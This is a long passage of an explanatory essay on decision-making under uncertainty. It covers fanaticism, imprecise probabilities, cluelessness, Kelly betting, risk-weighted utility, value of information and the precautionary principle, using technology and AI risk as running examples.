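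Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, would set formal decision theory aside when the values become huge, much as physicists avoid using a theory outside the range where it works. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that anyone who would respond in some definite way to each of the devil's offers is reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they use a theory. Schwitzgebel answers that it is reasonable not to decide in advance. That seems fair when the offers are hypothetical, but it doesn't help a foundation that has to choose between two grants this year.

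### Small probabilities and small differences

How far this applies to real risks depends on how much the decision-maker can change them. A 1% or 10% chance of catastrophe is not tiny, and a government that could cut such a risk by a tenth would be in much the same position as the owner of the dam. But one donor or researcher might change the probability by only one in ten billion, which looks more like the mugger's offer.

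Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, compares this to voting. A voter's candidate is usually fairly likely to win and fairly likely to lose, and one more vote raises the chance of winning very slightly. Most work on catastrophic risks has the same structure, and the usual ways of avoiding fanaticism don't apply to it. Tail discounting removes only the extremes, so it gives full weight to a fall in the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99999999%. A ceiling on utility can even strengthen the case for reducing the risk. If the future will probably be close to the ceiling, an extra benefit adds almost no utility, while extinction would lose nearly all the utility that the ceiling allows.

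Someone could still decide to ignore small differences wherever they occur. Tarsney proves that this leads to circular preferences. Suppose a woman will draw one of 1,000 balls from a bag, and each ball gives her 1,001 more years of life. She will always accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing many years in return for a sure extra year. So she accepts a trade that adds one year to every ball and takes 1,001 years from the first. She then accepts the same trade for the second ball, and for each of the others in turn. At the end, every ball has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so she is certain to get 1,000 years instead of the 1,001 she started with. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these gambles unranked rather than always refuse them.

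Given this distinction, working on a 10% risk is not made fanatical by the small size of one person's share of the work. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten billion saves 0.8 of a life in expectation among the eight billion people alive now, which is close to saving one person for certain. If a million people each contribute that much and their effects add up, they reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000 and save 800,000 lives in expectation.

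The distinction doesn't show that anyone's effect is one in ten billion, or that it is in the right direction, and nobody can measure a change that small. Tarsney adds that if history is very sensitive to small events, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The distinction also leaves open how much a far smaller effect should count when the stakes include the distant future. A risk reduction of one in 10¹⁵ saves eight millionths of a present life in expectation, but ten lives if 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. A donor who prefers that reduction to saving one person for certain relies almost entirely on counting those future people, and on valuing the last of them as much as the first.

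## What if no single probability can be defended?

A donor can't measure whether her gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. Probabilities can also be hard to defend when they are large and the event is common. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) imagine John, a 70-year-old smoker who wants to know his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. They entered his details into five medical websites, which gave 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. The estimates differ because the researchers behind them had to choose which patients to study, which facts to use and which statistical method to apply.

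Knight used the word *risk* only for cases where theory or long records supply the probability, and even John's case doesn't meet that standard. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave harder examples in 1937, such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, and concluded, "We simply do not know." A Bayesian would tell John to choose his own probability. Savage's theorem is an argument for having one, but it doesn't determine its value. If he picks 25%, he can't show that an equally careful person who picks 50% is wrong, and the difference could decide whether he buys insurance.

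### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many sensible people make and that no single probability can explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version with 90 marbles in an urn. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays the same prize:

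| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If r, b and y are the probabilities they give to the three colours, the first preference means that r > b. The second means that b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the pattern, because every bet wins either the same prize or nothing. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A yellow marble loses bets 1 and 2 and wins bets 3 and 4, so it shouldn't affect either preference.

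Some economists think people who avoid unknown odds are misapplying a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory, where a stranger who offers a bet on blue may well have filled the urn with yellow marbles. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, notes that people don't always avoid unknown odds, and tend to prefer the urn with unknown contents when there are ten colours instead of two. These points explain some behaviour, but they don't show that the Ellsberg choices are irrational. The probability of red comes from a count of the marbles, whereas the only basis for giving blue a probability of 1/3 is that there is no reason to choose another number.

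### Choosing with a range of probabilities

An *imprecise probability* represents a belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For the urn, the set contains every probability of blue from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee. Each member has a definite opinion and updates it by Bayes' theorem, but the members disagree, so the person they represent needs a rule for acting on their advice.

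Suppose a measure costing 1 would eliminate a risk of losing 100, and the probability of the loss is between 0.1% and 20%. The expected loss from doing nothing is then between 0.1 and 20. The measure is worth buying if the probability is above 1%, so a government that uses a single estimate of 0.5% will turn it down.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known alternative in 1989. Under their rule, *maximin expected utility*, the government rates each option by its worst expected result for any probability in the set. Buying the measure costs 1 whatever the probability, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 20 in the worst case, so the government buys. The rule also produces the Ellsberg choices, because the worst chances of winning the four bets are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

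Leonid Hurwicz's rule is less pessimistic because it gives some weight to the best case:

rating = α × worst expectation + (1 − α) × best expectation

The rating for doing nothing is a loss of 20α + 0.1(1 − α), which exceeds 1 when α is above 0.9/19.9, or about 4.5%. A government would therefore refuse the measure only if it gave the best case more than 95% of the weight.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use the whole set of probabilities rather than only the lowest and highest. The decision-maker gives each probability a weight, applies a curved function to the expected utility it implies, and averages the results using those weights. The weights represent her beliefs, and the curvature represents how much she dislikes not knowing the probability. Suppose the government gives 98% of the weight to a probability of 0.1% and 2%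 of the weight to a probability of 20%. The plain average is about 0.5%, which is too low to justify the measure. If the government squares each expected loss before averaging, doing nothing scores 0.98 × 0.1² + 0.02 × 20², or about 8. Buying the measure scores only 1, so it is now worthwhile.

Under *maximality*, an option is acceptable unless a single alternative is better than it under every probability in the set. Doing nothing is better at the probabilities below 1% and buying is better at the rest, so the government may do either. Hill reports several suggestions for settling such cases, including keeping to the status quo, postponing the decision and choosing at random. Keeping to the status quo would leave the risk in place only because nobody had dealt with it before.

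The rules differ further when there are more options. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Three of them are enough to show the differences:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Worst expectation | Best expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
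| B | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| C | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The worst-case rule picks C, but no member of the committee thinks C is the best bet. Members who put the probability of heads below 40% prefer A, and those who put it above 40% prefer B. At exactly 40%, A and B are both worth 2.40. Maximality allows all three bets, because neither A nor B beats C at every probability. A stricter rule called *E-admissibility* excludes C, because it allows only options that at least one member ranks first. Someone who finds C sensible values safety from her own uncertainty for its own sake.

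### Evidence, dilation and sequences of choices

The worst-case rule doesn't depend on how plausible the worst case is. In the example, the government would buy the measure whether most experts thought the probability was 20% or only one did. Hill gives a more extreme case, in which someone knows nothing about an urn's mixture of black and white balls, so her set of probabilities for drawing black runs from 0 to 1. Under the rule, she would rather bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn.

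She could avoid this by narrowing her set to, say, 40% to 60%. But if she narrows it because she is less cautious, and not because she knows more, the set no longer describes only her beliefs. Hill points out that this matters for public decisions such as climate policy, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values. He proposes using several ranges, one inside another. A government might be fairly confident that the probability is between 0.3% and 0.8%, and very confident that it is between 0.1% and 20%. It would use the narrow range when little is at stake and the wide one when a lot is. With the worst-case rule, it would turn down the measure if the possible loss were $100 and buy it if the loss were $100 billion, even though the measure costs 1% of the loss in both cases. This fits how people normally treat important decisions, but someone still has to choose how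 wide a range to use for each level of stakes.

A set can also be too wide to learn from. If it contains every probability from 0 to 1, it will still contain all of them after any ordinary evidence, because every possible result can be reached from some prior in the set by Bayes' theorem. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs doesn't have the problem. For example, if the range is 0.1% to 20%, evidence 25 times as likely if there is no danger would bring every probability in it below 1%, and evidence just over ten times as likely if there is a danger would bring every one above 1%. The objection is therefore serious for complete ignorance but not for a range with sensible limits.

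*Dilation*, in which evidence makes a belief less precise, is harder to accept. In an example based on one by the philosopher Roger White, a friend knows whether some claim is true, and you have no idea. He writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side of a fair coin and the wrong answer on the tails side, then hides which side is which. Before he tosses the coin, you give heads a probability of 50%. The coin lands showing "true". You now know that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Your credence in heads would have become just as imprecise if the coin had shown "false".

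This can give you a reason to avoid free evidence. Suppose you could have either $40 or a bet that pays $100 on heads. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $50, so you prefer it. After you look, its lowest expected value is zero whichever word you see, so under the worst-case rule you take the $40. You would therefore pay up to $10 not to look. Someone with a single probability for everything never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Defenders of imprecise probability answer that the word on the coin is relevant because each committee member learns something from it, though not the same thing. That explains why the range widens, but it doesn't make it reasonable to pay not to look.

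The philosopher Adam Elga found a similar problem in sequences of choices. Bet A loses $10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails. Bet B does the reverse. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and considers each bet alone refuses both, although together they guarantee a profit of $5. If she knows that B is coming, she can plan to accept both, and the rule will then require her to accept B once she has accepted A. Maximality still allows her to refuse both. Elga argued in 2010 that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid this, but other philosophers found one that does, and he acknowledged it in a correction. A government that judges safety measures one at a time could still reject two that would cover each other's failures.

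### Averaging over the set

A strict Bayesian sees no need for any of these rules. If the government can list the probabilities it considers reasonable, it can also decide how much credence each deserves and take the weighted average. This avoids dilation and never leads to refusing a guaranteed profit. But the weights are as open to dispute as the original probability. John could average the figures from his five websites and get 36%. However, two of the websites agreed exactly on both his figure and his wife's, so they may be using the same model, which he would then be counting twice.

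In the example of the measure, people can disagree about the weights and still get an average well above the 1% threshold. Equal weight for every value from 0.1% to 20% gives an average of about 10%. Spreading the weight evenly over the logarithm of the probability, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, gives 3.8%. To keep an average of 0.5%, the government could give the 20% figure at most 2% of the weight. If it considers 20% a serious possibility, its single estimate of 0.5% is probably a guess at the most likely value rather than an average.

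If a Bayesian puts all the weight on the two ends of the range, her averaging uses the same arithmetic as Hurwicz's rule, and she also buys once the 20% figure gets 4.5% of the weight. The two approaches differ when the worst case changes from one option to another. A Hurwicz pessimist treats blue marbles as scarce when she bets on blue and as plentiful when she bets against it. A Bayesian thinks it is unreasonable to believe both, so she must reject the Ellsberg choices.

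For a single decision about a catastrophe, averaging is usually the better answer. It provides much of the caution people want from the worst-case rule, because even a small weight on a high probability raises the average a lot. Published estimates of the risk from AI are spread about as widely as the range in the example, and a government that averages them can't ignore the high ones. Averaging is weakest where people can't suggest even rough weights or can't tell whether an action will do more good than harm.

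### Cluelessness about the long run

People often can't defend any single probability for the distant effects of what they do. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about these effects. Helping someone across a road may change when she gets home and, through a long chain of accidents, who is alive in a thousand years. The later effects could be enormous, but the helper has no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and argues that the helper can treat good and bad later effects as equally likely and decide based on the foreseeable ones.

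*Complex* cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides. Bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation save children's lives. The survivors may make their countries richer and more stable, but a larger population may also put more pressure on resources, and faster growth may bring dangerous technologies sooner. Unlike the accidents in the first case, these considerations don't match, so nobody can assume that they cancel.

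One response is to estimate every effect, add them up and choose the option with the highest total. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and accepts that it may be correct. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who wrote about the same charity in 2019, calls it the "Naive Response" because he thinks no single probability distribution can fairly summarise such conflicting evidence. Both philosophers explore imprecise probabilities as an alternative.

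Suppose a donation will certainly save one life, and the committee's estimates of its long-run effect range from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 lives gained. The total effect is then between 999 lives lost and 1,001 gained. Under maximality the donor may give the money or keep it, because some members favour giving and others favour keeping. If the donation saved ten lives, the range would be 990 lost to 1,010 gained, and she would still have no reason to prefer giving. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares about the distant future and takes this uncertainty seriously may be unable to justify the usual rankings of charities.

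*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) defends single probabilities against this argument. It explains the feeling of cluelessness as *fragility*: a donor has a best estimate but expects further thought or evidence to change it a great deal. A donor with a fragile estimate of +1 would give if she had to decide today, but would have a strong reason to investigate first. This fits how people act in other difficult cases, and it avoids the conclusion that saving ten times as many lives makes no difference. But the account assumes that the donor has a best estimate, which is the point in dispute. If she would have said −1 just as readily on another day, the sign of her answer is arbitrary.

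In another recent proposal, *bracketing*, the donor sets aside the effects she is clueless about and decides based on the rest. She could then give to the malaria charity for the sake of the children it saves. Bracketing matches common sense, but its verdict can depend on how she groups the effects. It also offers little help to people who mainly want to improve the distant future, because they may have to set aside most of the effects they care about.

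### Robust decision making

Planners of water supplies and flood defences have to make decisions even though philosophers haven't agreed on a rule. Many of them use *robust decision making*, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed for deep uncertainty. They start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than starting with a forecast and finding the best plan for it.

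The planners first agree on what counts as failure, such as a water shortage or a cost above some limit. They then simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of conditions such as rainfall, population growth and prices, without saying how likely any combination is. A computer searches the results for conditions common to the failures. The planners revise the plan to cope with those conditions, test it again, and compare the improvement with its cost. People consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask whether the remaining dangerous conditions are likely enough to justify paying for more protection. Someone who thinks a drought has a 10% chance and someone who thinks it has a 40% chance may support the same plan.

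In a well-known application published in 2010, RAND's Robert Lempert and David Groves worked with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's existing plan relied on using more groundwater and recycled wastewater. Simulations showed that costs could become very high under three conditions: a large drop in rainfall, a bigger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected, and less rain soaking through to the groundwater.

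Lempert and Groves then changed the plan so that the agency would monitor supply and demand and invest more whenever it foresaw a shortage. The revised plan had high costs in fewer of the simulated futures. The agency could therefore improve its plan without first settling how much the climate would change.

A drop in simulated failures would measure a fall in risk only if every future in the set were equally likely, and the method deliberately avoids assuming that. The results also depend on which futures the analyst includes, because the simulations can't show how a plan would fail in any others. Hydrologists have good models of how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has a comparable model of how advanced AI might cause a disaster. An analyst studying AI might therefore vary the inputs thousands of times and still miss the most important dangers.

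### Writing disasters for underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing disaster stories with insurers' estimates to address this gap. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. An agency writes a detailed story, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway, and sends it to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to its total, publishes the story with the estimates, and begins another.

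For each kind of disaster, the expected yearly loss is its frequency, λ, times its average cost, ξ. An analyst who doesn't take part might still think of the disaster unaided, with probability π. On average, her estimate of the loss is then wrong by:

error = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect a $200 billion event once in 500 years, an expected loss of $400 million a year. If the analyst has a 40% chance of thinking of the event, she will leave out $240 million of that on average. The formula gives the expected loss left out when a danger is overlooked, but it can't show that the process works, because it takes the underwriters' figures as the standard. Carpenter and colleagues accept that these estimates will contain errors and that there will be no real event to check them against. In their model the errors cancel out on average, but insurers who all make the same wrong assumption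 about AI would be wrong in the same direction.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is the most useful part of the design. A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and under the worst-case rule a single story could decide policy. Underwriters who didn't write the story can give it a frequency close to zero. But a detailed story, such as a nerve-agent attack on particular trains on a particular morning, is almost impossible as written, so the underwriters have to estimate the frequency of the whole class of similar attacks. The agency also has to make sure that two stories don't count the same class twice.

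A good story also shows where someone could have prevented the disaster, so a government can compare remedies as well as dangers. In the subway case, if the police were warned about the terrorist's questions to the AI system, they might check laboratories for the chemicals he needs.

Carpenter and colleagues list further weaknesses. Writers may keep producing disasters that resemble familiar ones, and real disasters may trigger each other, although the basic model treats them as independent. People who have imagined many dangers may also become overconfident about the rest. Terrorists could learn from published stories, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose an action missing from the list. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, although that would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

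## When is it rational to be cautious or to wait?

Not knowing the probabilities is one reason for caution, but people can have others even when they agree on every number. Suppose a government must decide whether to release a new technology. The country will gain 100 if the technology is safe and lose 400 if it fails, and the chance of failure is 10%. The expected value of release is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400, or +50, and it stays positive until the chance of failure reaches 20%. An official who still wants to hold back may think that the figures understate how much a loss would hurt, or that the country could not recover from a failure. She may give the worst case more weight than the expected-value calculation does, or she may expect to know more next year. Each reason requires a separate calculation, and some justify much more caution than others.

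### Diminishing utility

If the figures are amounts of money, the loss does more harm than its size suggests, because each unit matters more to a poorer country. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, a country whose total wealth is 5,000 should value the release at about 48, close to its expected value. A country with 500 should value it at only 1.6, and one with 450 should refuse. But if the 100 and the 400 are utilities, they already include this effect, and an official who adds a margin for it counts it twice. From here on, the figures are utilities.

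### Ruin and the Kelly stake

A gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. To maximise her expected money, she should stake everything on every toss. After ten tosses she will have, on average, 6.2 times what she started with. But she has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left, because she has to win all ten.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a fraction f of her money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many tosses she wins about 60% of them, so the logarithm of her money grows at this average rate:

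growth per toss = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, so 0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. For any even-odds bet with a chance p of winning, the general formula is f = 2p − 1. Staking 20% gives typical growth of about 2% per toss. If she stakes more than about 39% on each toss, she will eventually lose nearly everything, even though each bet is in her favour.

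Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin of this kind. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms, and they knew the odds. Winnings were capped at $250. About 95% of the participants would have reached the cap by betting a constant 10% to 20% of their money on each toss, but only 21% reached it, and 28% lost everything. Eighteen people bet all their money on a single toss.

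Kelly wrote that his rule had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. It works because she reinvests her winnings, so gains and losses multiply. Kelly imagined another gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return. Even a gambler who can reinvest doesn't have to follow the rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), the economist Paul Samuelson conceded that someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than he does, but he still preferred to act on his own taste for risk.

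Kelly's rule depends on features that a one-off risk to everyone lacks. Humanity can't limit its stake to a fifth when a technology affects everybody at once, and a single release has no long-run average. But part of the argument still applies, because ruin also destroys later opportunities and the loss should include them. If a failure would cost the country ten future projects worth 50 each, the loss is 900 instead of 400, and the expected value of release drops from 50 to zero. Correcting the size of the loss in this way can justify a great deal of caution, and anyone who maximises expected value should accept the correction.

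### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the rule of maximising expected utility itself. In her theory, people can agree on every probability and every utility and still reasonably choose differently, because they differ in how much they care about the worse outcomes. This isn't the ambiguity aversion of Ellsberg's urn, since the probabilities are known. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. With two outcomes:

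risk-weighted value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which is the same as imagining two independent attempts and counting only the worse result.

Suppose the technology has a 15% chance of failure. Its expected value is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400, or +25. The cautious official weights success by p², which is 0.85², or 0.7225. For her the value is −400 + 0.7225 × 500, or about −39, so she refuses. At the original 10% she would accept, because the value is +5. She accepts only if the chance of failure is below about 10.6%, while someone who maximises expected value accepts anything below 20%.

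The theory can explain choices of the kind Allais described. Many people prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98% chance of the same benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people may also prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. If the small benefit is worth 1, the first preference fits expected utility only if the large benefit is worth less than 2, and the second only if it is worth more, so no value fits both. With p², both preferences fit the theory if the large benefit is worth 10.

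Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the older theory can accommodate these choices too, if it describes the outcomes correctly. For instance, getting nothing after turning down a sure benefit may be worse than getting nothing without having had that option. Buchak replies that her theory is not just the older one with more complicated outcomes.

A more practical difficulty is that the verdict depends on how many decisions people consider together. Suppose a hundred independent technologies each have a 15% chance of failure. An official who uses p² rejects them all if she judges them one at a time, but accepts them all as a package, because the gains and losses largely even out and the risk-weighted value is about +1,500. This weakens the case for applying the theory to routine regulation, where governments make many similar decisions. It is less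 of a problem for a unique risk to everyone, because there are no similar decisions to offset it.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, see little reason to take other people's attitudes to risk into account, except perhaps when we act as their elected representative or legal proxy. In their example, Ann and Bob both have the Allais preferences. One policy gives Ann the small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of the large one. The other gives Ann the 98% gamble and Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit. Ann and Bob each prefer what they get under the first policy. Yet the chances can be arranged so that the two policies are equally likely to produce each pattern of benefits and differ only in who gets what. An impartial policy-maker then has no reason to favour the first policy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that a person's attitude to risk doesn't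 show what is in their interest.

### Does risk aversion favour extinction?

Risk-weighted utility can have very unwelcome implications when the whole human future is at stake. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies it to the view that protecting the distant future should be humanity's main priority. In the paper's model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion very happy years, worth 10¹⁹, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion miserable ones, worth −10¹⁹. It has a 1% chance of going extinct within a century, and otherwise its future is middling. A donation that makes extinction less likely makes both extreme futures slightly more likely. Because the happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one, the donation has an enormous positive expected value.

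Let r(p) = p^1.5. This represents moderate caution, since someone with this attitude would accept about 35 for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. The happy future's weight falls to (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The miserable future's weight is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. Although the miserable future is a hundred times less likely, it now counts for about five times as much. Under this model, survival looks like a bad gamble, and it is better to fund a charity that would bring humanity to a painless end.

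Pettigrew suggests that even people who don't mind risk may have to accept this. He compares them to the leader of a group of climbers roped together, who should turn back if some of the others would refuse a dangerous stretch, even if most would go on. He doesn't endorse the conclusion and expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

The result depends on some of those assumptions. With the exponent at 1.5, it reverses if the happy future is more than about two and a half times as good as the miserable one is bad. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also point out that the model omits the better option of working directly against what could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious people are, they should prefer shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a good one over shifting it to extinction. And since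 people won't all stop having children voluntarily, any real attempt to hasten extinction would probably involve war or disease and could make a miserable future more likely. In the climbing example, the leader may simply have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent.

Rethink Priorities found that the same kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for *preventing* extinction, because people who are risk-averse in this way want to avoid a catastrophe. The disagreement is about which outcome is worst, and an attitude to risk can't settle that. Rethink Priorities also describes people who dislike the risk that their own efforts will achieve nothing. They would put less money into preventing extinction and more into help that is almost sure to work.

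### What is it worth to find out first?

The chance to learn more can justify caution without any special attitude to risk. The *value of information* is the gain in expected value from learning something before choosing. Suppose the government could find out for certain whether the technology is safe. It would release the technology in the 90% of cases where it is safe, gaining 100, and withhold it in the other 10%, losing nothing. The expected value rises from 50 to 90, so the information is worth 40.

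Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one catches 80% of technologies that would fail, but also raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones:

| Test result | How likely | Chance of failure after this result | Contribution to expected value if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 83% | 2.4% | 0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 400 = +73 |
| Alarm | 17% | 47% | 0.09 × 100 − 0.08 × 400 = −23 |

The government should release the technology if it passes the test and hold it back if the test raises an alarm. This policy is worth 73, so the test adds 23. That is a little over half of what certainty would add, mainly because a false alarm holds back a safe technology.

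A test that can't change the decision is worth nothing. If this test caught only 20% of failures, releasing the technology after an alarm would still have a positive expected value (0.09 × 100 − 0.02 × 400 = +1). The government would release it whatever the result, so it shouldn't pay for the test. To change the decision, an alarm has to raise the chance of failure from 10% to above 20%, which requires a likelihood ratio of more than 2.25.

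For the same reason, information is worth most when the decision is close. Certainty is worth 4 at a 1% chance of failure, because the government would nearly always have been right to release. It is worth 80 at a 20% chance, where releasing and withholding are equally good, and 50 when failure and success are equally likely.

A small release is often the best test. If the government can let 1% of the population use the technology first, it risks 4 to gain 1, and it can extend the release to everyone only if nothing goes wrong. The expected value is 0.5 from the trial and 89.1 from the rest, or 89.6 in total, which is almost as good as knowing the outcome in advance. But this works only if the trial reveals the failures that a full release would cause. A small trial will show the effects of a drug that harms one patient in ten, but it may miss the danger of a technology that becomes harmful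 only once everyone depends on it.

### Option value and the cost of delay

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, applied similar reasoning to decisions that can't be undone, such as developing a wilderness. Comparing developing a valley now with never developing it leaves out a third option, preserving it for now and deciding later. If people may learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, which economists call *quasi-option value*, or simply option value. The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher relates it to later work on businesses, which may do better to postpone even a profitable investment if they can't recover the money.

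In the technology example, waiting for the imperfect test raises the expected value of not releasing yet from 50 to 73, so the option value is 23 if delay is free. This option value disappears if release is easy to reverse. If the government could withdraw a failed technology after losing only 50, releasing it at once would be worth 85, while testing it first would be worth 80. The government would do better to release the technology and watch what happens, because the test would lose more value through false alarms than it would save by preventing failures.

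Delay also causes losses. If each year without the technology means a loss of 5, a four-year test still leaves a net gain of 3, but a five-year test leaves a net loss of 2. Some of these losses, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a drug, are as irreversible as a failure, so waiting does not necessarily keep options open.

Waiting does not by itself produce new information. The astronomers who postponed planning a mission to asteroid 2024 YR4 knew that telescopes would soon improve their estimate, but a government that delays a technology without funding any research may face the same 10% risk a decade later, having lost ten years of benefits. If a rival country releases the technology in the meantime, the delay may not even postpone the danger. Anyone modeling when to launch or pause AI has to estimate both how much people would learn during a delay and what they would lose by it.

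### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties express caution through a *precautionary principle*, but the versions differ greatly. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Anyone who accepts expected value should agree. The owner of the dam was right to pay for the repair at a 1% chance of failure, even though nobody had proved that the dam would fail.

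Strong versions of the precautionary principle require people who want to do something new to show that it is safe. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects that inaction carries risks too, so a rule against every risk of serious harm forbids all the options. Long testing protects some patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. His most detailed case is a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six lives a year to more than a hundred. Spending on that scale can also cause deaths, perhaps as many as 30, because poorer people are less healthy. Higher bills might also drive some households to private wells with more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people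 notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

This is a decisive objection to the strong version as a general rule, but a weaker one to requiring developers to supply evidence. A company usually knows more about its product than the public does and can test it more cheaply, so it is sensible to make the company pay for the test worth 23. Demanding proof of safety is a mistake because no test of this kind can provide it. Even after a pass, the chance of failure is 2.4%.

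Other philosophers have tried to save the principle by limiting it. One precise version is *maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst case. It forbids releasing the technology even if the chance of failure is one in a billion, since −400 is worse than zero. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Stephen Gardiner's proposal to use maximin only when four conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The technology example fails the first two, because the probability is known and a gain of 100 is worth having.

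A less extreme alternative is *minimax regret*. Regret is the gap between an outcome and the best the government could have achieved in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Releasing a technology that fails gives a regret of 400, and withholding a safe one gives a regret of 100, so the government would again withhold it. If a safe technology were worth 500, the government would release it under minimax regret but still withhold it under maximin. Minimax regret accounts for lost benefits, but it ignores how likely each outcome is.

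In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein himself defends a version of the precautionary principle for the worst catastrophes on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. Only the third could require anything beyond expected value, because the first two are reasons to calculate it properly and act on the result. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he adds that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size should pay for the option of preventing it later, which is the reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry.

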